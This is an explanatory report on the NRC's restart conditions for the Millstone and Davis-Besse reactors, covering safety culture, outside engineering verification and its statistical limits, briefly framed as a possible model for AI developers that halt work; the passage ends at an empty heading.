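# Outside Verification and Safety-Culture Tests Before US Reactor Restarts, and Their Use for Halted AI Developers

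## Why were Millstone and Davis-Besse kept shut?

Millstone Nuclear Power Station in Waterford, Connecticut, and Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station in Ohio each stood idle for more than two years while their federal regulator withheld permission to restart. Millstone's owner shut its three reactors, Units 1, 2 and 3, between November 1995 and March 1996. Davis-Besse's owner shut its only reactor in February 2002. In both cases the regulator came to doubt the organization as well as the machinery, and it wanted evidence on both before allowing a restart. An AI developer (a company that trains and deploys frontier AI models) that halted work over failures in its own organization would have to address much the same doubt, and the reactor cases are one possible model for doing so.

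The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's reactors, began work in 1975. Schaefer's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) recounts that critics had attacked its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for trying to regulate nuclear safety while also promoting nuclear power. The Commission proper consists of a handful of voting members, and the NRC's staff inspect plants, draft orders and advise those members. A licensee is the company that holds a reactor's operating licence and is responsible for its safety. Millstone's licensee was Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, and Davis-Besse's was FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, part of FirstEnergy.

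### What a licensee has to keep in order

Normal operation doesn't show whether a reactor is safe, because much of its safety equipment does nothing until an accident. Engineers rely instead on the design and licensing basis, the documented requirements that a plant's equipment and operation must meet. The licensee sets out much of this basis in a Final Safety Analysis Report, which it must keep up to date. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) gives a simple example of a plant that didn't match its documented design. The pool for used fuel at Millstone Unit 1 should have had half-inch holes in its return piping to break any siphon that might drain the water. The licensee left the holes out of the work instructions when it rebuilt the pool's racks in 1978 and 1988, and it ran the cooling system without them until 1995.

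A corrective action program is the licensee's system for recording such problems, finding their causes and fixing them. An official of Millstone's present owner told The Day that a worker who notices a fault in equipment or a procedure writes a condition report, which goes into the system for review (*Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). The fault may be small. For example, the NRC (2026) cited Unit 3 because the licensee had stored the governor of a safety pump without the oil that the manufacturer recommends. Plants also run an employee concerns program, which lets staff report concerns confidentially outside the management line. A worker who trusts neither route can go straight to the NRC.

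Whether people use these channels, and whether the organization responds, depends on its safety culture, the values and habits that determine how much weight it gives safety against other aims. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) traces the term to a 1991 International Atomic Energy Agency document, which calls for safety issues to receive, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

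The NRC (1999) used interviews and company files to reconstruct an episode at Millstone Unit 1. An engineering group had to decide whether a check valve still did its part in sealing the containment, the structure that holds in radioactivity after an accident. The group had no money to test the valve. Its engineer concluded that the valve would leak after 22 years without maintenance, and he wrote up two options: shut the reactor until someone had assessed the valve, or rely on the precise wording of the licence and run until the next refuelling. Colleagues asked him to put the second option first, and he agreed. The licensing department then drafted its own paper, which declared the containment operable. The dispute lasted three years, until Unit 1 supervisors and staff voted 17 to 1 that the containment had not been operable. By then, an outside firm had tested the valve and found its reliability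 unacceptable. A manager later wrote of the episode that people at the unit were "reluctant and afraid".

The last phrase refers to a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and the concerns get resolved. This is only one part of safety culture, and the Davis-Besse consultants warned that open reporting does not by itself ensure the other parts.

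### Millstone: from one petition to three idle reactors

When a reactor refuels, its operators move used fuel from the core to a spent-fuel pool, where water removes the heat the fuel still produces. In its safety analysis for Millstone Unit 1, the licensee assumed it would normally move a third of the core, but it routinely moved the whole core. On 21 August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, and a citizens' group named We the People petitioned the NRC to suspend the unit's licence. They filed under section 2.206 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which lets outsiders ask the NRC for enforcement. They alleged that the company had knowingly broken its licence for about 20 years and had used false statements to win earlier changes to it, as Taylor (1996) reported to the Commission in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station,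 Unit 1*.

The NRC took almost four years to answer in full, but its staff authorized whole-core transfers at Unit 1 under new safeguards earlier, on 9 November 1995 (NRC, 1995). In the NRC's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999), the director of its reactor office held that the routine transfers had broken no commitment. The licensee had told the staff about them at a meeting in 1988, and the NRC encouraged them as a way to reduce risk during a shutdown. But the director found that the licensee had started to move fuel sooner after shutdown, when the fuel is hotter, than its analysis assumed. It had also cooled the pool using unapproved and unanalysed arrangements, and had twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. The director attributed all this to "careless disregard" of NRC requirements.

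So the petitioners lost on the point they had pressed hardest but won on a related one. The licensee could have caught the problem itself. The NRC told it that company staff had modelled fuel transfers to support requests for licence changes, and that no one involved had questioned whether the model matched what operators did. The petition's larger effect was indirect. While following it up, NRC staff began to find a broad range of discrepancies between the plant and its documents.

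By then Unit 1 was already off, as the licensee had shut it on 4 November 1995 for a refuelling that was to take 50 days. On 13 December the NRC demanded a sworn account of how the licensee would keep the unit within its licence. Unit 1 never ran again, and in July 1998 the licensee decided to close it permanently.

The company shut Unit 2 next, on 20 February 1996, after concluding that debris could clog valves in the high-pressure safety injection system, which forces water into the core after a pipe breaks. Two days later it issued Adverse Condition Report 7007 (ACR 7007), which explained why Unit 1's safety analysis report contained so many inaccuracies. The NRC summarized the explanation in an August 1996 order, which its chairman, Jackson (1996), sent to members of Congress. The company had found errors and omissions in the original report of 1986–87. Its administrative programs did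 not fully cover NRC requirements, and staff had not fully carried out those programs. Managers had repeatedly left known weaknesses uncorrected, and oversight groups had failed to tell them that there was a pattern or how serious it was. The company acknowledged that, because of these kinds of causes, Units 2 and 3 and its Connecticut Yankee plant might have similar problems.

Unit 3 was running at full power at the time, and NRC inspectors had no comparable list of defects for it. They went back for a special inspection and found the same kinds of fault. On 30 March 1996 the licensee shut Unit 3 as well, because isolation valves serving a turbine-driven feedwater pump did not meet NRC requirements. Soon afterwards the licensee found that it had not properly accounted for temperature in its stress calculations for pipes in a containment spray system. Both faults had existed since the reactor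 first started, more than ten years earlier.

Some of the defects in the August order sound trivial. At Units 2 and 3, the licensee had installed transmitters with their plastic shipping plugs still in place, although the vendor's instructions called for stainless steel plugs. Other defects could have been serious. At Unit 2, an undocumented modification ran a strainer's backwash line through an opening under a wall to a point just outdoors, where the line froze and disabled both trains of service water.

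The licensee decided to restart Unit 3 first. On 20 June 1996 it sent the NRC a list of 881 design and configuration deficiencies, 378 of which it would correct before restart. On 2 July it raised the total to 1,187 and the number to correct before restart to 597.

### Why the NRC stopped taking the licensee's word

The lengthening list did not reassure William Russell, who signed the August order as director of the NRC's reactor office, though such a list can mean that people are looking for problems. He wrote that the licensee's own repair programs would not be sufficient by themselves, given its record of leaving corrective action incomplete. His evidence went back to September and October 1991, when two internal task forces identified significant weaknesses in how the company controlled the configuration of its plants. The company's oversight groups either overlooked these weaknesses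 or did not get them corrected, and five years later it was asking the NRC to rely on a new plan to fix the same problem.

Millstone's handling of workers' concerns had a similar history. In August 1991 a company task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 an outside evaluator the company had hired found that the attitudes of the 1980s persisted. In January 1996 another internal team concluded that the program for handling safety concerns had been, and still was, ineffective. According to NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), these studies found in common that managers lacked accountability, resolved problems inadequately, and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The January 1996 team also found that individual managers were generally unable to admit a mistake.

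The NRC had meanwhile begun its own study, setting up the Millstone Independent Review Group in December 1995 to examine how both the licensee and the NRC had handled ten years of employee concerns and allegations (complaints taken to the regulator). Millstone had averaged 42 allegations a year, which the group took as a sign that the licensee's own channels were not resolving workers' concerns. The figure alone would be weak evidence, because an outspoken workforce can also produce many complaints. But the group also studied selected cases in depth and found repeated discrimination, managers with little skill in handling concerns, and employees who believed that those responsible for discrimination went undisciplined. It judged that the vast majority of the complaints had little safety significance, though a few did turn out to matter.

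The group's most damaging finding was that NU's management had already heard of every problem, often from its own assessments. "None of the findings of this team are new," the group wrote in its executive summary, which the NRC released in October (NRC, 1996). It traced the repeated problems to a failure of leadership at the top of the company, which it saw as central to Millstone's trouble with its employees.

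Another NRC team later reviewed three cases of alleged retaliation and found adequate evidence in two. The NRC reported that the company had discriminated against three employees, in 1993 and 1995, for raising safety concerns. The 1993 case concerned supervisors who had championed safety issues and lost their positions in a reorganization. The team did not find sufficient evidence in the third case, which involved three dismissals in 1996.

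It is less certain how far fear explains the state of the plant. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attributes the accumulation of problems to workers' fear of retaliation if they reported them. The NRC was more cautious in its October 1996 order, inferring from the number of defects then coming to light that some employees had been reluctant to speak up. But NRC inspectors also found that the company's quality audits were generally effective at spotting weak programs, and that managers responded to them slowly and incompletely. Managers' inaction was therefore a problem as well as workers' silence, and an outside check that addressed only the silence would have left many known defects unfixed.

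In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, then a record. Half of it was for failures of corrective action. NRC officials wrote that none of the violations had harmed public health or safety, but that many reflected a "deficient safety culture" fostered by plant and corporate management. The licensee had already admitted the violations discussed at a conference with the NRC and conceded that its people focused on justifying deficiencies instead of correcting them. The fine was small compared with the other costs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, repair bills and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities.

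Reviews also found failings in the NRC's own oversight of Millstone. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman about its Inspector General's findings, the NRC (1995) said its regional staff had known that Unit 1 moved the whole core, but not that this departed from the normal case in the safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed chances to evaluate the practice. The Inspector General saw no sign that the staff had conspired to hide anything. The Millstone Independent Review Group was blunter about how NRC staff handled allegations. It found that they tended to regard allegations as a burden that distracted from more important work, reacted too weakly to claims of discrimination, and lacked good methods for judging whether workers felt free to speak.

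In a wider review of troubled plants, *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the NRC had let safety problems persist because it trusted redundant design to keep reactors safe and relied heavily on operators' assurances that they intended to make changes. The NRC also had no process for checking that a plant's managers were competent. These criticisms help explain why the NRC turned to outside verifiers at Millstone, where its own inspectors had been in contact with the plant throughout.

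### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor's lid

At Davis-Besse, a single defect was enough to keep the reactor shut. The licensee shut it down on 16 February 2002 to refuel it and to inspect the tubes that carry the control-rod drives through the vessel head, the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The inspectors found signs of cracking. In March, workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity in the head beside it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through cracks in the tubes, and the acid had eaten into the steel. CBS News, citing a GAO study, reported that the hole had nearly gone through the head. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC rated the finding red, the highest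 of its four colours for safety significance, whereas the badly stored governor at Millstone in 2026 was rated green, the lowest.

Both the licensee and the NRC had received warnings. Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection in the autumn of 2001 because of cracked nozzles of this kind, but the NRC allowed it to wait for its scheduled outage. GAO auditors concluded that an earlier shutdown would have revealed the hole. They also found that NRC inspectors at the plant had known of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion but had not recognized their importance or fully passed the information on.

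The NRC's reason for agreeing to wait is disputed. Its Inspector General concluded that the staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks in large part because they worried about the financial effect of a shutdown on the owner. The NRC's chairman sharply criticized that report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC (2004) also objected that a draft of the GAO study did not give a balanced view of the agency's conduct. Six weeks can hardly account for a hole of that size, so the delay matters more as evidence about the NRC's judgement. If the Inspector General was right, the regulator had weighed the owner's revenue against an inspection of a vital barrier, the kind of trade-off that a sound safety culture is supposed to prevent in a licensee.

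FirstEnergy first analysed how corrosion had made the hole in the reactor head and then, in a separate study of August 2002, why its staff had failed to notice. Over the next seven months it produced more studies, on engineering capability, the company's nuclear safety review board and corporate management. In the title of one from November 2002, listed by the NRC (2004), the company conceded a "lack of operations centrality" in maintaining the plant's safety focus and a lack of accountability to operations by other groups. In other words, the people who ran the reactor had not been at the centre of decisions about its safety, and other departments had not answered to them for it. Public Citizen, a campaign group, went further in *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*. The group pointed to an emphasis on production over safety in FirstEnergy's report to the NRC,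 and blamed financial motives for the company's resistance to an earlier inspection.

The two plants failed in different ways. Millstone had hundreds of mismatches between the plant and its documentation, most of them minor on their own, and a documented history of mistreating people who complained. Davis-Besse had one grave defect that grew while both its owner and its regulator had signs of it. At both plants, management had the relevant information and did not act on it.

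### What kept the reactors from restarting

The licensees began all four shutdowns themselves, two for routine refuelling and two because equipment at Millstone did not meet requirements. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC the power to close a plant, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) criticized the agency for lacking guidelines on when to use that power and for shutting some plants but not others with similar problems. The NRC did not need to use it at Millstone and Davis-Besse because the reactors were already shut down, so it only had to set conditions for their restart.

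The NRC's mildest tool was a demand for information under 10 CFR 50.54(f). The licensee must answer in writing, under oath or affirmation, but the demand does not require anyone outside the company to confirm the answer. The NRC uses the answer to decide whether to suspend, modify or revoke the licence. It sent Millstone letters making this demand for each unit between December 1995 and April 1996, and those for Units 2 and 3 required an answer at least seven days before restart.

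The NRC went further with its watch list, a register of plants with weak performance. Callan (1998) explains the list's categories in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. In January 1996 the NRC put all three Millstone units in Category 2, for plants that may keep operating but whose weaknesses call for closer attention. In June it moved them to Category 3, which requires a plant to stay shut until its licensee shows that it has established adequate programs and put them into practice. A Category 3 plant also needs the Commission's authorization to restart, so the decision on Millstone now belonged to the Commission's voting members rather than the company.

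The NRC used orders to make its conditions legally binding. A confirmatory order turns promises a licensee has already made into binding requirements. On 13 August 1996 the Millstone licensee promised in writing to submit to an independent engineering review, and agreed not to take any unit critical (start its chain reaction) until the Commission approved. The next day the NRC issued a confirmatory order establishing the Independent Corrective Action Verification Program (ICAVP), an outside engineering check that each unit had to complete before restart. The licensee consented and waived its right to a hearing, so the order took effect at once. The NRC imposed a second order, on 24 October 1996, without relying on prior consent. That order required outside oversight of how Millstone treated workers' concerns. The licensee had 20 days to answer and could ask for a hearing.

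At Davis-Besse the NRC used a confirmatory action letter, which records what a licensee has agreed to do. Such a letter lacks the binding force of an order, but the NRC can issue an order if the company breaks its word. In the letter of March 2002, FirstEnergy agreed, among other things, to obtain the NRC's approval before restart. According to a later NRC inspection report, the agency's managers then placed the plant under Manual Chapter 0350, the internal procedure for overseeing a reactor in extended shutdown. The staff had also followed this procedure at Millstone. A special oversight panel drew up a list of requirements for FirstEnergy. The company had to show that the plant's safety systems would perform as designed and that it had dealt with the failings in management and safety culture behind the corrosion.

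## How did outside engineers check Millstone's repairs?

The order of 14 August 1996 required the Millstone licensee to find and correct the mismatches between each reactor and its design and licensing basis. An outside engineering firm would then check how thoroughly the licensee had done so, through the ICAVP. The results mattered mainly for what they implied about the parts of the plant that the outside engineers did not examine.

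Under the order, the outside firm had to write an audit plan and get the NRC's approval for it. In the plan, the firm had to choose systems by their importance to safety and give assurance that its findings on them would be representative of the other systems. For each chosen system, the firm had to review every modification since the reactor's first licence, compare the plant as it stood with its documents, and confirm that the procedures for operating, maintaining and testing the system incorporated the design requirements. The firm had to send its findings to the NRC and the licensee at the same time. The licensee had to answer each finding in writing, say whether it agreed, and keep reporting until it had finished every correction.

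### The licensee's review came first

Taylor (1997), in *Millstone Restart Review Process*, told the Commission that the staff expected the licensee to find and correct its defects before the outside engineers inspected the plant. He defined a defect as any condition that put the plant outside its licensing basis. Any defect the outside engineers found would therefore count against the licensee's whole repair program, as well as needing repair itself.

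At Unit 3, the licensee reviewed all 88 systems it had classed as safety-related, significant to risk, or both. It estimated that the review took about 700,000 person-hours, according to *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998). The review led to 223 plant modifications, 195 procedure changes and 491 changes to the safety analysis report.

Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that the licensee proposed and the NRC approved, then spent about 160,000 hours on the outside check. About 75 reviewers worked on it at any one time, and they examined roughly 1,500 calculations, 2,600 drawings and 690 procedures. The NRC staff had modelled the check on design reviews of new reactors that were close to getting an operating licence, but it was much larger. Taylor noted that those earlier reviews had typically covered one to three systems.

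The two stages overlapped. Sargent & Lundy started on 27 May 1997, when the licensee had declared its search for problems complete in half of the systems. It did not declare the search complete in all of them until 17 July. The test would have been clearer if the licensee had finished searching first, because a fault that an outside engineer finds during the licensee's search is not proof that the licensee would have missed it.

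### Three ways of looking at the plant

The check had three tiers. In Tier 1, Sargent & Lundy examined almost every aspect of 15 of the 88 systems, an approach engineers call a vertical slice. One was the recirculation spray system, which helps remove heat from the containment after an accident. For a system like this, the reviewers checked whether it could move enough water and heat and would still work if one component failed. They also checked its power supply, pipe supports and resistance to earthquakes. They read the maintenance procedures and training documents, and walked through the plant to compare the installed equipment with the drawings.

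The 15 systems connected to 51 others, and the reviewers followed those connections only a limited distance. In piping, for example, they generally stopped at the first isolation valve in the neighbouring system and the first structural support beyond it. They also accepted some of the licensee's figures for other systems' electrical loads without verifying them.

Tier 2 checked the assumptions about equipment that the safety analysis report uses to predict how the reactor would behave in a set of accidents. They included how much water a pump delivers and whether a valve closes, and the NRC called them critical design characteristics. Sargent & Lundy listed these characteristics for 22 systems that limit the effects of an accident, and looked for a test or calculation to support each one. Most of these systems were outside the Tier 1 sample, so Tier 2 extended the check to more of the plant,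 though in much less depth. The staff's plan for Tier 2 left out passive features such as pipe supports.

In Tier 3, Sargent & Lundy examined how errors could enter the plant's design. A licensee can alter a reactor without a formal design change, for instance by revising a drawing, adjusting the setpoint at which an instrument acts, or replacing a part with a supposedly identical one. The firm reviewed the procedures for 11 such processes, then about 300 past changes to systems outside the Tier 1 sample, drawn from each five-year period since the unit received its licence. Taylor explained that the licensee, in analysing its own failures, had found that change processes could introduce errors into the design basis.

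The firm also reviewed the licensee's repairs, including a sample that the NRC picked from systems outside the 15. It asked whether the licensee had found the cause and looked for the same fault elsewhere, and whether the repair solved the problem.

### From suspicion to closed report

Sargent & Lundy recorded its findings in discrepancy reports, which could cover very minor matters. Report 0331, for example, concerned the normal position of a drain valve on a filter unit, and the firm classed it as a problem with a drawing.

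Any reviewer who suspected a mismatch could open a report. The firm then classified the report as valid or invalid based on the information it had. It sent both valid and invalid reports to the NRC and the licensee at the same time, with a copy to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, which the state of Connecticut had set up. Two business days later, the firm posted the report on a public website, where the licensee's answer would also appear.

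Each valid report had a significance level, and the licensee had to respond to the report. Sargent & Lundy might then ask for more information. If the two still disagreed about the level or the proposed repair, the NRC decided. Otherwise, the firm could close the report in one of three ways. It could accept that nothing was wrong, accept that the licensee had already found the problem, or confirm the report. It confirmed a report once both sides agreed that the problem was new and the repair was adequate, and the licensee had done the work needed to restore the design basis. A report awaiting only that work was "pending".

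The NRC defined four levels of significance. Many safety systems have duplicate sets of equipment, called trains, so that the system still works if one fails. The two highest levels distinguish between problems that disable one train and problems that disable the whole system.

| Level | What the engineers found | Effect on the scope of the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system did not meet its design or licensing basis and could not do its job | The NRC would probably add one or more systems |
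| 2 | One train of a system did not meet its basis and could not do its job | The NRC would probably have similar faults looked for in other systems |
| 3 | A system did not meet its basis but could still do its job | The NRC could widen the check if the licensee's corrections were ineffective, or if it had not dealt with a pattern of such faults |
| 4 | The system met its basis, but there was a minor slip in arithmetic or an inconsistency between documents | The NRC would widen the check if a pattern of errors cast doubt on the design basis and the licensee had not dealt with it |

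The licensee had to restore compliance for every confirmed finding at Level 3 or above before restart. It could correct Level 4 findings after restart, but promised to do so by the end of the next refuelling outage.

The NRC staff did not set out the right-hand column until 30 January 1998, eight months after Sargent & Lundy began. They did so in a letter to the licensee, in response to a finding by the NRC's Inspector General and concerns from the advisory council and the public. Members of the public had asked for fixed triggers, so that a given finding would automatically widen the check. The staff refused, saying that detailed design reviews were too complex for automatic thresholds. Their argument had some merit, because two Level 3 findings can differ greatly in what they imply about the rest of a plant. But the refusal left the decision to the NRC's judgement when most of the evidence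 was already in and restart was near. It also meant that a Level 3 fault, which was a defect by Taylor's definition, would not widen the check as long as the licensee corrected it well.

### What the check found at Unit 3

By 21 May 1998 Sargent & Lundy had issued 1,100 preliminary reports. It judged 126 of them invalid, which left 974 for the licensee to answer. Of the 934 that were then closed, the firm accepted that 241 described no real discrepancy and that the licensee had already identified the problem in another 98. It confirmed the remaining 595. Together with three pending reports, these made up 18 findings at Level 3 and 580 at Level 4, with none at Level 1 or Level 2.

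The Level 3 findings varied. One was that the licensee had not obtained the NRC's permission to depart from the engineering code for a temporary repair. Another concerned a calculation about fragments thrown from broken fan blades. The Level 4 findings had more in common, since about 40% of them concerned calculations.

Callan attributed the large number of calculation errors to a difference in method. The licensee had checked the inputs, assumptions and methods of its calculations and whether the results were reasonable, whereas Sargent & Lundy had checked the calculations line by line. He argued that if the licensee's quicker method had been missing important errors, the line-by-line review would have produced findings at Level 1 or 2. This is a fair argument about serious faults in the systems the firm reviewed, but it is less convincing as evidence that the licensee would control its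 design properly in future. Sargent & Lundy concluded that the licensee had the programs to do so, but also reported that two of the licensee's databases contained enough errors and omissions to make them suspect as a source for design work. It advised engineers not to rely on a third database, covering cables, without checking it first. The licensee did not have to act on these recommendations before restart.

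The staff checked Sargent & Lundy's grading. Early on, they told the firm to reconsider the levels of some reports and to reissue others it had dismissed as invalid because they concerned only minor editorial errors. Later, inspectors examined about 70 Level 4 reports, concentrating on those where the plant differed from its drawings, because an unanalysed difference might belong at Level 3. They agreed with the firm's original grading of the reports they inspected, although the licensee's own review had moved one report up to Level 3.

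### What NRC inspectors added

The NRC ran its own inspections alongside the outside check, which took about 12,000 hours. Callan counted 28 violations equivalent to Level 3 from these inspections, while Sargent & Lundy found 18 in more than ten times as many hours. The comparison is somewhat favorable to the inspectors because they could go straight to likely problems, while the outside firm had to work through whole systems, and because many of the violations they found were lapses in procedure. Even so, the inspectors found faults that the licensee had missed in 700,000 hours of work.

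Nine of the 28 came from a single system that was not in Sargent & Lundy's sample. In August and September 1997, six inspectors examined the charging system, whose pumps help cool the core in an emergency. They found that air trapped in dry piping of the recirculation spray system might reach these pumps and the safety injection pumps. A pump that fills with air can stop moving water, a failure known as air binding. The licensee had declared its search for problems complete in July without identifying this one. The licensee later convinced the NRC that the trapped air would not have stopped the system from working, so the fault counted as equivalent to Level 3 and no higher.

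The licensee responded with a further review of about 25 systems that would start up after a small pipe break. Six people worked on it for eight weeks and reported 14 more problems, 12 of which the licensee had to close before restart. The NRC treated this as equivalent to widening the ICAVP, so it did not ask Sargent & Lundy to review more systems. That seems generous, because the company searching for similar faults had itself missed the trapped air, and the NRC's inspectors were the only outsiders who checked its work.

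The inspectors also examined systems that Sargent & Lundy had reviewed, where they found three violations. They considered the firm's work generally thorough but asked for more review of several points, including whether a single failure in certain control circuits could affect both trains and how the licensee had calculated radiation doses. The additional reviews produced no new findings. These requests expanded the outside check slightly, though the staff never formally widened it.

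A failure in the recirculation spray system showed the limits of checking designs on paper. The licensee had found that the system's four pumps might not have enough pressure at their inlets after an accident. To reduce the flow, it put a plate with a narrow opening in each pump's discharge pipe, immediately upstream of an expansion bellows (a flexible section that absorbs pipe movement). The licensee knew this arrangement was unusual. It had Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, analyse the risk of cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse in fast-moving water, and consulted the maker of the bellows.

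During flow tests, the metal liners inside the bellows came loose, and in some cases pieces broke off and travelled down the pipe. The licensee recovered everything except possibly nine small fragments, which it judged harmless. Much of the credit for the discovery belongs to its test engineers, who had noticed the pipe shaking from side to side. The first three pumps passed the manufacturer's vibration limits, but those limits covered only movement along the pipe. The engineers obtained limits for all three directions, and the fourth pump failed them. Workers then took the piping apart to move the plate and found the damage.

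Callan recorded the NRC's concern that Sargent & Lundy had not identified the problem. The firm replied that it had relied on the Westinghouse analysis and knew that tests would follow. The analysis assumed a flow of 2,200 gallons a minute, while the tests ran at about 2,700, so the failure did not prove the analysis wrong. The licensee replaced the bellows with rigid pipe, and Sargent & Lundy reviewed the new design at the NRC's request. The licensee also checked about 195 other modifications from the same shutdown for similar mistakes. The episode was awkward for a program meant to verify repairs, because a repair had caused the damage and the design review had missed the problem before a physical test revealed it.

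### How much can 15 systems say about 88?

Sargent & Lundy found no Level 1 or Level 2 fault in 15 systems. It is tempting to treat this as a statistical result, so it is worth working out what it would mean if someone had drawn the 15 at random. Suppose that 14 of the 88 systems had a serious defect, and that the reviewers never missed one in a system they examined. All 14 would escape only if every one of them fell among the 73 systems outside the sample. The chance of this is 73 in 88 for the first, then 72 in 87 for the second, and so on down to 60 in 75 for the fourteenth:

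(73/88) × (72/87) × … × (60/75) ≈ 0.057

That is a chance of about 6%. With 15 defective systems it falls to 4.6%, just under the conventional statistical cut-off of 5%. A clean random sample would therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than 15 systems, or about one in six, had a serious defect. This is not very reassuring for a nuclear reactor, and the sample is much more likely to miss smaller numbers of defects. If five systems were defective, it would include none of them 38% of the time, and if only one were, it would miss it 83% of the time.

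The calculation also assumes that the reviewers caught every serious defect in the systems they examined. If they had caught only four in five, the chance of missing all 14 defective systems would rise to about 11%.

The NRC staff had considered a statistical sample and rejected it. Taylor reported that it would take a sample of 59 systems to be 95% sure that 95% of the systems had no defects, and he considered the cost unjustifiable. A sample of 59 is right for a very large population, but 39 would be enough for 88 systems, which is still more than twice as many as Sargent & Lundy examined in depth. Taylor also objected, more convincingly, that the systems were too different to treat as interchangeable. One system might only start a diesel generator, while another distributed power across the plant.

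The actual sample mixed judgement and chance. The staff chose the first four systems: service water, which carries heat away from plant equipment, and three that work together to spray and cool the containment. They gave most weight to each system's importance for risk, but also considered its complexity, the number of past modifications and any history of problems. The reasoning is that if the systems with the most opportunities for error are sound, simpler ones probably are too. This reasoning doesn't yield a probability, and it is only as good as the criteria for picking the systems.

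Members of the public drew the other 11 systems at random. The NRC offered the advisory council 24 systems in nine groups, and audience members at a council meeting picked two groups, the emergency diesel generators with their supporting systems and a set of ventilation systems. Two groups out of nine is a very small sample. Even if six of the nine had contained a serious defect, the draw would have had about an 8% chance of missing all six. The systems within a group are also related, so the eight of the 15 that belonged to the diesel generator group don't provide eight separate pieces of evidence about the rest of the plant.

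The draw was more useful for stopping the licensee from preparing. It took place on the evening of 17 July 1997, the day the licensee declared its search for problems complete, so the company could not have known which groups to search most carefully. The draw was also a small test of the staff's judgement. The ventilation group produced eight of the 18 Level 3 findings, while the staff's own four systems produced five in total. This suggests that criteria based mainly on risk are a poor guide to where ordinary nonconformances will turn up. It does not show that the staff had misjudged where the serious risks were, because none of the eight would have stopped a system from working.

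The strongest reason to generalize from the sample is that the licensee had put all 88 systems through the same review, so a sound result in 15 of them is evidence about the people and methods used on the other 73. That evidence is weaker if the quality of the work varied between systems, and the air-binding problem is a reason to think it did. Callan rightly limited his conclusion, since Sargent & Lundy had Level 3 findings in every group it examined. He accepted that other systems probably contained similar faults and argued only that these would also be of low significance.

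### Unit 2: an older plant with more findings

The licensee didn't need an outside check at Unit 1 because it decided to close the unit. At Unit 2 it hired a different firm, Parsons Power Group, again with the NRC's approval. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999) describes the same three tiers, four levels and public draw, but reports worse results for the licensee.

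| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside engineers | Sargent & Lundy | Parsons |
| Systems in the licensee's review | 88 | 63 |
| Systems examined in depth | 15 | 11 |
| Accident systems checked in Tier 2 | 22 | About 56 |
| Past changes sampled in Tier 3 | About 300 | About 460 |
| Person-hours | About 160,000 | About 271,800 |
| Level 1 or 2 findings | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 findings | 22 | 75 |
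| Level 4 findings | 580 | 521 |

The Unit 3 figure of 22 is the later count that Travers used, after Sargent & Lundy had settled its last open reports. The Level 4 figure for that unit is from May 1998. The Unit 2 hours include management and administration. Technical work accounted for 223,500 of them.

Travers gave several reasons why Unit 2 had more Level 3 findings. Its design was older and its licensing basis less clearly defined, and Parsons generally read ambiguous documents strictly. Some findings required only small document corrections. About 20 others were in areas, such as the separation of electrical cables, that the licensee had already marked as troublesome but was still investigating when Parsons arrived. These reasons are reasonable, and the last is a direct result of letting the two stages overlap, but they explain only part of the gap. Without those 20, Unit 2 still had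 55 findings, two and a half times as many as Unit 3, even though fewer of its systems were examined in depth.

The substance of Parsons's findings also matters more than their number. Parsons reported that the licensee's procedures did not clearly explain how to carry design requirements through into the plant and its instructions. The procedures also did not ensure that the figures in the accident analyses matched the plant as built and the procedures that operators followed. The fuel transfers at Unit 1 had involved this kind of mismatch. In response to Parsons, the licensee widened its own review again and strengthened its design manual. NRC inspectors judged this response adequate, and, as at Unit 3, the staff saw no need to widen the outside check.

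The staff made one change they had earlier called impractical. At Unit 2, Parsons reviewed a sample of 30 of the licensee's own corrections, and the sample would grow automatically if any of them proved to have a Level 3 problem. The rule covered only a small part of the work, but it showed that the NRC could commit in advance to looking further when it found a certain kind of fault, at least where the sampled items were similar enough to count.

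## What made the outside engineers independent?

Sargent & Lundy's findings on Unit 3 were useful to the NRC only if the firm was willing to report faults its client would rather not hear about. In January 1997, before the NRC had approved any firm, Taylor recorded that people living near Millstone doubted a contractor would do this. They objected that the licensee would choose and pay the contractor, which would earn much of its income from nuclear power companies. A firm that criticized Northeast Utilities harshly might lose future work there, and other utilities might hesitate to hire it.

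The NRC could limit the firm's ties to Northeast Utilities but could do much less about its dependence on the industry. Taylor admitted it would be hard to find a competent firm that had never worked for the licensee. In February 1997 an NRC official, Philip McKee, told a public meeting that the agency wanted independence in a relative sense, according to minutes published by Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1998). The staff accepted that a contractor with too many technical or financial dealings with the licensee could not count as independent, though Callan does not quantify the limit.

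### Ties to the licensee

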